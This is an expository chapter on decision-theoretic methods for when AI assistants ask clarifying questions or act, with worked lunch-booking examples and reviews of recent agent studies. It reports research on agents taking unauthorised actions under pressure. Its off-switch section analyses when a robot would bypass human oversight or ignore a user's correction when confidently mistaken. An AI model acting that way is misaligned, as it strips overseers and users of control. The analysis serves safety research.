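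Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that current agents often fail to respect limits under pressure, even when the pressure doesn't come from an attacker. In 87 matched pairs, ordinary pressures led to unauthorised actions in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious instructions planted in the task. They also write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them, but their data don't support this rate for everyday use. They started from known failures and built pressure to overstep into the tasks, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others.

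Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they contacted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of task. But they didn't assign agents to ask or not to ask, so greater caution in some runs may explain both the questions and the lower rate of violations. The simulated user was also almost scripted to refuse improper proposals, whereas a real user might approve one without reading it or click "always" to stop the prompts.

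## When a clarifying question is worth asking

Asking about Friday's lunch would be the best choice at any confidence between 0.167 and 0.90 if users always answered correctly. But users sometimes misread questions or tap the wrong button, which makes asking less valuable. How much less depends on what the assistant would do after each possible answer.

### What an answer adds to a decision

The *value of information* is how much better the system can expect its decision to be after an answer than before it, leaving out the cost of asking. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, defined it for people deciding whether to run an experiment. For each possible result, they work out how much the decision-maker would gain by switching from the action they would otherwise have taken to the best action given that result. They then average these gains, weighted by the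 probabilities of the results. In symbols, with y standing for an answer:

value of information = Σ P(y) × (value of the best action after y) − value of the best action now

At a confidence of 0.6, the assistant's best choice without asking is to do nothing, which is worth 0.64. A perfect answer always leads to an outcome worth 1, so asking can add at most 0.36.

Now suppose the error rate is 0.1. The user says yes with probability 0.58, which raises the confidence to 0.931, and the assistant books the lunch, for an expected 0.931. The user says no with probability 0.42, which lowers the confidence to 0.143, and the assistant does nothing, for an expected 0.914. The average is 0.924, so the answer adds 0.284. After subtracting 0.1 for the interruption, asking is still 0.184 better than doing nothing. (As before, all the lunch numbers are illustrative.)

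A clarifying question has value only if some answer would change the assistant's action. Suppose booking is the best action whether the user answers yes or no. The assistant's confidence may rise or fall after the answer, but on average it equals the current confidence, so the average value of booking after the answer is the same as the value of booking now. If a no would instead make doing nothing better than booking, the assistant gains by switching after a no and loses nothing after a yes, so the question has positive value. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture notes on statistical decision theory, proves both results for any number of actions and answers.

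This happens at quite ordinary levels of confidence. At 0.95, the odds that the user wants the lunch are 19. A no with an error rate of 0.1 divides them by 9, which leaves a confidence of 0.679, still above the threshold of 0.625 for booking when the assistant can't ask again. The assistant would book whatever the user said, so even a free question would be worthless. (An assistant that asked, got a no and booked anyway would also infuriate its user. If that conclusion seems absurd, the prior or the error rate is probably wrong.)

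The value of information is never negative, because the system can always ignore the answer. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives the geometric version of this argument. Plotted against the confidence, the value of each action is a straight line, and the value of the best action is the highest line at each point, which forms a curve that bends upwards. An answer can move the confidence above or below its current level, and because the curve bends upwards, the average value across the possible answers can't be less than the value at the current confidence.

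The argument depends on the assistant knowing how reliable the user's answer is. Suppose its confidence is 0.8 and it believes the error rate e is 0.1, when it is really 0.3. It calculates that asking has a net value of 0.832, compared with 0.80 for booking, so it asks and does what the user says. At the true error rate, the net value of doing this is only 0.696. A better-informed assistant would have booked straight away, because even a no would have left its confidence at 0.632.

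*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that an answer can also add value by changing what the agent is authorised to do. This can make a question worth asking even when the system is already confident about the user's intent. An assistant that is 99% sure its user would pay a restaurant's deposit learns almost nothing about intent by asking "May I use your card?", but a yes allows it to pay the deposit.

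### Reducing uncertainty is a different goal

Choosing questions by how much they reduce uncertainty can favor a question whose answer wouldn't change the assistant's decision. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It is one bit for a fair coin toss and 0.971 bits for the lunch at 0.6, so a perfect answer about the lunch would remove 0.971 bits. If the assistant has no idea whether the colleague prefers Thai or Italian food, a perfect answer about the food would remove a full bit. The food question would therefore rank first, although the assistant would make the same decision about Friday either way.

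Measuring only uncertainty about the intent doesn't solve the problem. At a confidence of 0.95, an answer with an error rate of 0.1 removes an average of 0.115 bits of uncertainty about whether the user wants the lunch, but can't improve the decision. Entropy also doesn't account for the stakes. At 0.93, a perfect answer is worth 0.07 for the ordinary booking and 0.35 for the non-refundable table, even though the assistant is equally uncertain in both cases.

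In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on Decision Analysis* (1983), Howard criticized attempts to use Shannon's theory outside communications. Under that theory, losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information if they are equally probable. Howard argued that no theory based on probabilities alone could capture how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

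His example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, the best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to this. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, although the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide. Knowing the rival bid is so much more valuable because the company can bid just below it and be sure to win, or stay out if the price is too low. Knowing its own cost helps the company avoid unprofitable bids but doesn't tell it whether it will win.

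### Noisy answers narrow the asking range

The same calculation gives the value of asking at any confidence and error rate. A user who wants the lunch gets 1 if they answer correctly and 0.4 if they answer wrongly. A user who doesn't want it gets 1 or 0. If the assistant follows the answer, then

value of asking = p × (1 − 0.6e) + (1 − p) × (1 − e) − 0.1

Setting this equal to the value of booking, p, gives the upper end of the asking range. Setting it equal to the value of doing nothing, 1 − 0.6p, gives the lower end:

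upper end = (0.9 − e) / (1 − 0.4e)

lower end = (0.1 + e) / (0.6 + 0.4e)

| Error rate e | Value of an answer at p = 0.6 | After the cost of asking | Asking range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.360 | 0.260 | 0.167 to 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.284 | 0.184 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.208 | 0.108 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.132 | 0.032 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.056 | −0.044 | none |

As the error rate rises, the range of confidence in which asking is worthwhile shrinks from both ends. It disappears at an error rate of about 0.37, where the two ends meet at a confidence of 0.625. At higher error rates, the assistant should never ask; it should book if its confidence is above 0.625 and do nothing if it is below.

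Less reliable answers can justify acting at a lower confidence. The assistant's confidence already includes everything it knows about Friday, so noise in a future answer only makes asking less useful. Suppose its confidence is 0.86. With perfect answers, asking is worth 0.90 and beats booking. With an error rate of 0.1, the user says no about 21% of the time, and about two in five of those noes come from users who want the lunch. Asking therefore prevents some bookings that users wanted, which lowers its value to 0.834, and the assistant should book.

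Noise also makes doing nothing the best choice more often when confidence is low. At a confidence of 0.25, asking is worthwhile if the answer is always accurate. But with an error rate of 0.1, a quarter of the yeses come from users who don't want the lunch, and the assistant does better by doing nothing than by asking.

The amount by which noise lowers the action threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. For the non-refundable table, where an unwanted booking is worth −4, an error rate of 0.1 changes the asking range from 0.167–0.98 to 0.58–0.965. The upper end barely moves because acting on a guess is still very risky. The lower end rises much more because a single mistaken yes can lead to an unwanted booking. When mistakes are serious, unreliable answers mainly widen the range in which the assistant should do nothing.

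The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied error rates of roughly 0.15 for strong preferences and 0.29 for slight ones. If those figures held for lunches, a question would usually be worth asking when the user cares about the answer, but when they barely care, it would be worth asking only in a narrow band of confidence around 0.62. The error rates are rough, so the exact band is unreliable, but it is plausible that asking is worthwhile more often when the user cares more. If clearer wording cuts the error rate from 0.3 to 0.1, the question's net value at a confidence of 0.6 rises almost sixfold.

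### When to stop asking

After a noisy answer, the assistant could ask again. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that the loss from asking should never exceed the expected loss from deciding now. At a confidence of 0.6, the expected loss from deciding now is 0.36. If each question adds a loss of 0.1, a fixed plan of more than three questions can't be worthwhile. Applying the same limit after the first answer gives a tighter bound on the number of questions. With an error rate of 0.1, the expected loss is 0.069 after a yes and 0.086 after a no. Both are less than the 0.1 loss from another question, so the assistant should ask at most once.

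Repeating a question is more attractive when each question carries a smaller penalty and the answers are less reliable. Suppose a one-tap notification carries a penalty of only 0.02, and users answer it wrongly 20% of the time. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed the method for this kind of problem, in which evidence arrives one piece at a time and each piece carries a penalty. The tester sets two boundaries and collects evidence until it crosses one of them. *Sequential Decisions* explains that if every observation carries the same penalty and the two possible errors have fixed penalties, the best rule is to stop once the probability of one hypothesis is high enough or low enough.

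For the lunch, the best rule is to keep asking until one answer leads by two. If yes leads, the assistant's confidence is 0.96 and it should book. If no leads, its confidence is 0.086 and it should leave the invitation alone. This takes 2.9 questions on average and ends with the wrong reading about 6% of the time. Always asking five questions and following the majority gives almost the same error rate, but asks unnecessary questions of users who gave the same answer from the start. The lunch rule is an example of Wald's test. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

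Finding the boundaries is harder than valuing a single question, because the value of asking now includes the option of asking again later. The standard method, backward induction, starts with a maximum number of questions. It finds the best choice at each confidence level when no questions are left, uses that result to find the best choice when one is left, and continues up to the maximum.

A common shortcut treats the next question as the last and stops when its value is less than the penalty for asking it. In the notification example, this one-step rule stops too soon. After one yes, the confidence is 0.857, and another single answer would add only 0.011 to the expected value, less than the 0.02 penalty for asking. After one no, the confidence is 0.273. A yes would bring it back to 0.6, where the best choice is still to do nothing, so by the one-step calculation another answer is worth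 zero. The one-step rule therefore always stops after one question, with an expected value of 0.828, compared with 0.896 for the best rule.

The one-step rule does worse still with the non-refundable table, where the assistant needs a confidence of 0.893 to book without asking. Starting from 0.6, one yes raises the confidence only to 0.857, so no single answer can change the decision and the rule never asks. But two yeses raise it to 0.96, which is above the threshold. Asking once, and again only after a yes, raises the decision's expected value by 0.150, before subtracting an average of 0.031 for the questions. The one-step rule misses this gain in a case where mistakes are expensive and checking matters most.

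Howard's contract shows a milder form of the same effect. Learning the company's cost adds 1/96 and learning the rival bid adds 27/96, but learning both adds 29/96, slightly more than the sum. Knowing its own cost is worth more to the company when it also knows the rival bid, because it can then take the contract exactly when the rival bid is above its cost. An assistant that values each question separately will miss gains like this when a decision depends on a combination of facts, such as whether the user is free and whether they like the colleague.

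Some recent assistant designs nonetheless use one-step calculations, including those in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) and *Value of Information* (2026). This is reasonable when a second question would rarely help enough to justify bothering the user. Wald's test also makes unrealistic assumptions here, namely that answers are independent and that every question bothers the user equally. A person who gets the same notification four times will probably repeat their first answer, and the fourth notification will annoy them more than the first. The assistant would need questions that approach the decision differently, such as asking about the user's plans for Friday instead of repeating the question about the invitation.

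### The off-switch game

A machine that lets a person overrule it is much like one that asks a question. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with three options. It can take an action immediately, without human oversight; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for them.

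If the human always decides correctly, the robot has no reason to disable the off switch, because the human will stop it only when its action would be bad. Waiting for the human's decision is therefore at least as good as acting immediately or shutting itself off, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. According to the paper, this is the theorem that information never has negative expected value.

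The lunch example gives the same numbers in this form. Compared with doing nothing, a wanted booking gains 0.6 and an unwanted one loses 1. At a confidence of 0.6, booking straight away is worth 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.04, while waiting for a user who never errs is worth 0.36. If the user errs with probability e, waiting is worth 0.36 − 0.76e, which is 0.284 at an error rate of 0.1 and zero at about 0.47.

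An assistant that asks a question can ignore the answer, but a robot that leaves its off switch alone must accept the human's decision, so deferring can be worse than acting. At a confidence of 0.95 and an error rate of 0.1, booking is worth 0.520 and waiting is worth 0.508. A machine that simply maximises expected value would bypass the user for a gain of only 0.012.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

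Δ = σ² × R − |μ| × C

where R is how much the human's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, as its value increases, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty about what the human wants makes waiting more attractive, provided that the human's choices track the action's value. If they don't, R is zero and the human's interventions are no more informative than lightning strikes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows where it should go and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

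Later analyses find the same trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less reason to let a human switch it off if it is very certain of what they want and knows they are irrational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate what they want. Again, a robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the paper doesn't claim that uncertainty is sufficient.

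In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Making it more uncertain than that, as a designer might do to keep it deferential, strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

The main objection to relying on this result for safety is that the robot defers only because the human is a useful source of information. In the game, the human's decision is the only source. The paper concedes that if there were others, the robot might do better to disable its switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. An assistant with access to a user's mailbox, calendar and location has many other sources, and its reason to let the user decide weakens as it learns from them.

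The paper also leaves open what happens when the robot's model is wrong, which is arguably the more serious gap. When the user wanted lunch on Tuesday, which wasn't on the assistant's list of intents, the assistant reached a confidence of 0.968 in "book Friday". If the user then said no, and such answers had an error rate of 0.1, its confidence would fall only to 0.769. It would book anyway, because it would calculate that the user's objection was probably a mistake. A system can therefore lose its incentive to accept correction when it is confidently mistaken. This is a strong reason to treat permission as a filter on the available actions, as proposed earlier, rather than rely on a system's uncertainty to make it defer.

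### Whether people ask this way

Users are accustomed to help from other people, so it is useful to know whether people weigh questions similarly. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, predicted that people ask when their *expected regret* is high. Expected regret is the average amount by which their best available action falls short of the one they would choose with full information, and it equals the value of a perfect answer. For the lunch at 0.6, it is 0.36.

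In their first experiment, 125 people read scenarios such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks there are. Participants could reply with the whole list, name only the drinks in one of two categories, or ask what the customer was after. The researchers varied whether customers were equally likely to want either category or almost certainly wanted one, and whether each category had two or four options. Each person saw all four combinations.

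With the longer list, participants' odds of asking were about five times as high when they were unsure what the customer wanted (log-odds effect 1.58, 95% credible interval 0.75 to 2.48). With the shorter list, uncertainty had no clear effect on asking (−0.21, interval −0.99 to 0.58), and unsure participants more often recited everything.

Expected regret explains this pattern. Someone who doesn't know which category the customer wants can always recite the whole list, so their expected regret can't exceed the penalty for doing so. When the researchers fitted their model to the responses, they estimated this penalty at 0.32 for the long list and 0.11 for the short one, on a scale where a perfectly targeted answer is worth 1. They estimated the chance of guessing the wrong category at 0.49 under high uncertainty and 0.17 under low uncertainty. With the long list, expected regret is therefore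 0.32 when uncertainty is high and 0.17 when it is low. With the short list it is 0.11 in both cases, because reciting four drinks is better than guessing even when the guess would probably be right.

The model reproduced how often people asked clarifying questions and predicted their responses better than versions that left out either the cost or the uncertainty. It didn't fully capture which answers people gave when they didn't ask. For example, they tended to choose the category mentioned last, a tendency unrelated to regret.

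The second experiment tested physical actions instead of answers. The researchers recruited 120 people, excluded two who failed attention checks, and gave the rest instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In some scenarios a mistake was trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, and in others it was serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to act, ask for clarification or do something else.

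Any uncertainty raised the rating for asking by 19.9 points (interval 14.8 to 24.9). Going from low to high uncertainty, such as from two cabinets to three, made no further difference (0.03 points, interval −5.0 to 5.2). Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by 4.5 points (interval 0.4 to 8.5) and lowered the rating for acting by 6.6 points (interval 3.5 to 9.7).

These results support expected regret less well than the first experiment does. Asking did not increase when there were three cabinets instead of two, even though a random guess is then wrong two thirds of the time instead of half, which raises regret. Introducing some uncertainty raised the rating for asking by 21.2 points when stakes were high and 18.6 when they were low, but expected regret predicts a much larger difference when a mistake means a broken door. The paper's summary that people seek clarification in proportion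 to the risk of substantial loss is therefore too strong. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first use a rough threshold to decide whether they know enough to act, and only then compare actions. That account fits the jump from no uncertainty to some, but they fitted their model only to the first experiment, so they have not tested it on the second.

Participants also had no reason to doubt the answers they would get, since a friend presumably knows where the pots are and a customer knows what they want to drink. Neither experiment varied how inconvenient it was to ask or how reliable the answer was, so the experiments don't show whether people ask less when answers are noisy, as they should according to the lunch calculation.

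## How language-model agents choose between asking and acting

The lunch assistant can work out when to ask because its designer gave it two intents, an error rate and a table of utilities. A language model asked to "sort out lunch with my colleague" has none of these, so it has to estimate them or use a method that doesn't need them.

### Asking when the model is unsure

The simplest method is to tell the model in its prompt to ask if anything is unclear. The model then decides as it writes, without a separate calculation. In the comparisons in *Value of Information*, this worked better than never asking, but it was inconsistent and always did worse than more structured methods. The researchers blame the model's confidence, which is often poorly calibrated.

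A more explicit method has the model state its confidence as a number and ask the user whenever the number falls below a fixed level. But a single number doesn't show why the model is unsure. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of an agent shopping for a shirt. The agent should proceed carefully if it is unsure because the shop sells many similar shirts, but ask if it is unsure because the user never mentioned a size or colour.

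Matsnev's prompt has the model report two numbers at every step: its confidence in the next action, and its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. The model asks the user a question only when the second number reaches a threshold. Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. The measure was the F1 score, which is high only if an agent asks in most of the incomplete tasks and in few of the complete ones. On the household tasks, the average score across five models was 73% higher than with a single confidence number, and 36% higher than with a single number that the agent could look back on in later steps. However, the F1 score treats every incomplete request as needing a question, even when the missing detail matters little to the user.

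*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) draws a similar distinction without relying on the model's stated confidence. In its method, IntentSim, the model writes a clarifying question and samples several possible user answers. The method then groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If the question is "Should I book Friday?" and six of ten sampled answers mean yes and four mean no, the entropy is 0.971 bits. If all ten are different ways of saying yes, they form one group, so the entropy is zero and the question is unnecessary.

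Older methods measure how much the model's answers to the original request vary, but answers also vary when the model doesn't know the facts. If a user wants a restaurant's phone number and the model invents a different one each time, the answers differ even though the request is clear, and asking the user a question wouldn't help. Zhang and Choi tested IntentSim on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It was consistently better than existing uncertainty measures at identifying cases where clarification would improve the result.

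Like all entropy measures, IntentSim does not account for the stakes. It also covers only the possibilities that appear in the model's sampled answers. If none of them mentions next Tuesday, the possibility that the user wants lunch that day adds nothing to the entropy.

### Why a fixed threshold fails when costs change

Any method based on uncertainty needs a threshold at which to stop asking, and designers usually find one by trying several on sample tasks. But the right threshold depends on the penalties involved. When answers are reliable, the lunch assistant should ask if its confidence is below 0.90 when a question carries a penalty of 0.1, or below 0.98 when the penalty is only 0.02.

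*Value of Information* argues against hand-tuned thresholds and proposes computing the value of each question instead. The model assigns probabilities to the possible intents. For each candidate question, it estimates how likely each answer is under each intent, then re-estimates the probabilities of the intents as if it had received that answer. The agent uses these estimates to calculate the question's value of information. It asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. The method allows only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable.

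One of their tests is a guessing game with two versions. In one, the agent identifies an animal from a set of 100, and a correct answer is worth 1. In the other, it diagnoses one of 15 diseases, and a correct answer is worth 10. The researchers tried nine settings of the rival methods and compared their own method with whichever did best at each cost. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

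| Cost per question | Best tuned rival | Rival's score | Value-of-information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative changes as the penalty for asking rises, so a designer who chose a 90% threshold when the penalty was low would have the wrong rule when it was higher. The value-of-information method adapted without retuning. It performed best at the three lowest penalties but did worse than the best alternative at the two highest. The researchers report that it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across all their tasks and both models.

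The method depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. If they are, an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking does at least as well on average as one that never asks. So unless the negative score in the last row is a fluke, the model must have overestimated how much the answers would help.

Someone still has to choose the penalty for asking a question and decide that a correct diagnosis is worth ten times as much as a correctly identified animal, although the paper calls the method parameter-free. These values have a meaning outside the software, so designers can debate them with users, which is hard to do with a threshold of 0.9.

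### Assistance games

The user in this framework only answers questions. Real users also correct an assistant after it has acted, and a wrong guess that is easy to correct may bother them less than a question. Comparing the two requires a model of the whole interaction.

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and a machine work for the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016, and the off-switch game is a small example. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* adapts it to conversations. The user starts with an intent, θ, that the assistant can't see, and makes a request. The two then take turns. The assistant can ask a question, give an answer or do something in the outside world, and the user can reply, correct it or end the conversation. Both receive the same total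 reward:

reward = G(s, θ) − C

G(s, θ) is how well the final state s serves the user's intent, and C is the burden on the user of reading questions, writing replies and dealing with wrong actions.

The assistant shares the user's reward, so it asks when the answer is expected to raise that reward by more than asking lowers it. Nobody has to program it separately to ask or to stop asking. It also doesn't have to find out exactly what the user wants, because G can take any value between complete failure and complete success. For example, a private hold on Friday serves several possible intents reasonably well, which may be good enough.

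To solve such a game, a designer has to assume how likely a user with each intent is to send each message. The game then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem for the assistant alone in which the user's intent is hidden. No one can solve it exactly when intents and messages are free text, so the paper's method, REVOIR, looks only one exchange ahead.

### How REVOIR decides

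At each turn of a conversation, REVOIR goes through four steps:

1. A language model proposes several intents that fit the conversation, five in the question-answering tests. It then scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits. The scores, rescaled to sum to one, are the system's belief.
2. The model drafts an action and scores it against every proposed intent. The average of these scores, weighted by the belief and reduced by any cost to the user, is the value of acting now.
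3. The model writes several candidate questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent, updates the belief, drafts a new action and scores that. The weighted average, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
4. If the best question is worth more than acting, REVOIR asks it and starts again after the reply. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose the model proposes "lunch on Friday", "lunch on another day" and "no lunch", and scores them 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each score by the total gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the illustrative utilities from earlier, booking Friday has an expected utility of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a private hold and 0.46 for doing nothing.

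The assistant could ask "Shall I book Friday?" If the user says yes, booking is worth 1. If they say no, the assistant still doesn't know whether they want another day or no lunch, and its best option is a hold worth 0.675. The average is 0.87, or 0.77 after subtracting 0.1 for the interruption, so asking is barely better than booking. "Which day suits you, if any?" is a better question. If the answer is reliable, the assistant can do the right thing in every case, including proposing a different day, so asking is worth 0.90 after the same subtraction.

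*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) also notes that a user may answer a yes-or-no question with a bare "no", which rules out one reading without identifying the intended one. It suggests showing the user the possible readings and letting them pick. This also helps users who don't know enough to describe precisely what they mean.

REVOIR's belief is only loosely Bayesian, because the model rates how well each intent fits the conversation instead of multiplying odds by likelihood ratios. The researchers considered using the probabilities the model assigns to text, but these often change with typos or text length. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. In one comparison, REVOIR at its lowest setting processed about four times as much text as an agent that simply reasoned before each step.

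The question-answering tests penalize messages by their word count. The user sets a budget for how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within the budget have no penalty, and above it the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the budget. A ten-word question that fits the budget therefore has no penalty, even if it interrupts a meeting. An assistant that sends notifications would need to add a fixed penalty for interrupting, like the 0.1 in the lunch example.

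### Results on ambiguous questions

The first test used 2,000 ambiguous questions. One was about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could mean the 1947 film or a later version with a different actor. A second language model played a user with one meaning in mind, and a third scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

The two main alternatives to REVOIR used the same kind of belief but different rules for asking questions. One chose questions by information gain (the expected fall in entropy), and the other asked until entropy fell below a tuned threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini, both came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. They kept asking while there was anything left to learn about the user's intent, even when the answer wouldn't improve. Agents that only reasoned before each step asked very few questions and gave less correct answers.

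The gains look smaller with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. It scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and 0.619 when it could see the right answer and only had to put it into words. REVOIR's best score was 0.553, after 5.6 questions on average, which closed a little under half of the gap between those two scores. An ordinary reasoning agent scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions, and REVOIR scored barely higher, 0.544, with about the same number of questions.

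Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered directly after some reasoning than when it used any of the interactive methods. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from the original film, the remake and the television versions, so the user could find the one they meant. The scoring rules did not penalise the extra length. People in the bar experiment did much the same when they recited a short list of drinks instead of asking what the customer wanted. Covering every reading works when a wrong reading only adds a line of text, but not when the assistant has to commit to one action, such as accepting lunch on either Friday or Tuesday.

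### Why corrections reduce the need to ask

In a second version of this test, the user could correct a wrong answer and the assistant could try again. The next table shows how REVOIR's behaviour changed with Llama 3.1 8B. The budgets are the number of words the user is willing to read and write per message.

| Word budget (read / write) | Questions without corrections | Questions with corrections | Corrections | Questions plus corrections |
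|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| 200 / 100 | 3.95 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 3.07 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when it could expect corrections, and its answers were slightly better. It also needed fewer clarifications in total, counting both questions and corrections, at every budget except the smallest, where the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24. The researchers' other methods asked more questions when they could expect corrections. The version with an entropy threshold went from 3.9 questions to 9.9, and users still had to correct it about twice per conversation.

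REVOIR asks less because a correction carries information, just as an answer does, and the user only has to supply it when the guess was wrong. A question takes up the user's time every time. So if a wrong guess does no harm beyond the effort of correcting it, acting is better than asking whenever

chance of error × cost of a correction < cost of a question

Suppose the burden on the lunch user is 0.2 for a correction and 0.1 for a question. At a confidence of 0.6, the average burden of acting is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is less than 0.1, so the assistant should act and let the user object. At a confidence of 0.4, the average burden rises to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the assistant should ask.

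The condition about harm is essential. An answer on a screen meets it, and so does a draft in the user's own calendar, but an acceptance that the colleague has already read does not. Users also have to speak up. The simulated user issued a correction whenever an answer missed their intent, as long as the limit on clarifications allowed it. Real users often let a mediocre answer stand, and then the assistant gets neither a good outcome nor any information. (REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the leading intent, so it also expects few corrections when it is confidently wrong.)

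### Results on household tasks

The second test used a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. An agent had to complete tasks such as making an omelette for a user. It couldn't see the user's preferences, which might include non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score was the share of these preferences that the final result satisfied.

With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users who appeared in the examples and 56% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked by about six percentage points. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52%, roughly the same as the agent that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions.

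About half of REVOIR's lead over the fine-tuned model thus depends on the examples. The rest can't be credited entirely to better questions, because REVOIR asked all its questions before planning, while its rivals mixed questions with actions. The researchers consider asking first a handicap for REVOIR. The test's penalty was only 0.0005 per question, so it can hardly explain why REVOIR asked so few. REVOIR stopped asking when it predicted that another answer would not improve the plan.

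### What simulated users leave out

All the users in these conversations were simulated. The researchers also tested REVOIR with an inattentive simulated user who brushed off one clarifying question in five with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR's internal model of the user didn't include such replies, but it still had the highest correctness when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, its correctness was the highest or within 0.004 of the highest.

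This is reassuring about users who give unhelpful answers, but it is little evidence about users who give wrong ones. A brush-off is about equally likely whatever the user wants, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it wastes a turn without misleading the agent. But a user who taps "yes" by mistake moves the agent's belief in the wrong direction. The lunch calculation shows that such errors narrow the range of confidence in which asking is better than acting, but the paper doesn't test whether REVOIR asks less when more answers are wrong.

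Nine people checked how realistic the simulated user was by reading finished conversations and judging whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations, including 64 of the 71 in which it accepted the answer but only 8 of the 18 in which it rejected it. Real users would probably have accepted some of the answers that the simulated user corrected, so the tests may overstate how much clarification people need.

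Simulated users also never lose patience. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating clarification as an effective remedy while overlooking the long, frustrating conversations it can cause. REVOIR penalises words but not the annoyance that builds up with each question. Its other main limit is that it looks only one exchange ahead, which can make it ask too few questions, as the one-step rule did in the lunch example.

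### Training a model on what its questions achieve

REVOIR simulates possible replies every time it decides. Training a model in advance to ask useful questions takes less computation per decision, but it requires a way to score the questions.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model called a clarifier to assist a separate agent on customer-service tasks. After each of the agent's actions, the clarifier sees the result and either asks the user a question or stays silent. During training, the researchers know the user's true goal, so they can measure how probable the model finds the text of that goal before and after the exchange:

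reward = average log-probability of the true goal after the answer − average log-probability before it

The averages are over the words or word fragments of the goal. Silence earns exactly zero, and a question that distracts the model earns less than zero, so the clarifier learns to ask only when the answer is likely to help. The simulated user in training reveals a detail only if the question is specific, which keeps the clarifier from earning its reward with a generic "Can you tell me more?"

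Across five agents, the average success rate was 23.6% without a clarifier and 27.3% with the trained one, which asked 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps overall. An untrained model several times larger asked 2.6 questions and lowered the success rate to 23.0%.

The choice of reward affected how well the clarifier worked on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers also trained a clarifier using another model's ratings of its questions as the reward. It did just as well on new retail tasks similar to those in its training, but on unfamiliar airline tasks the agent succeeded only 8.0% of the time, compared with 14.3% with no clarifier and 17.3% with the information-gain version. Evidently, questions that another model rates highly don't always help the agent complete its task.

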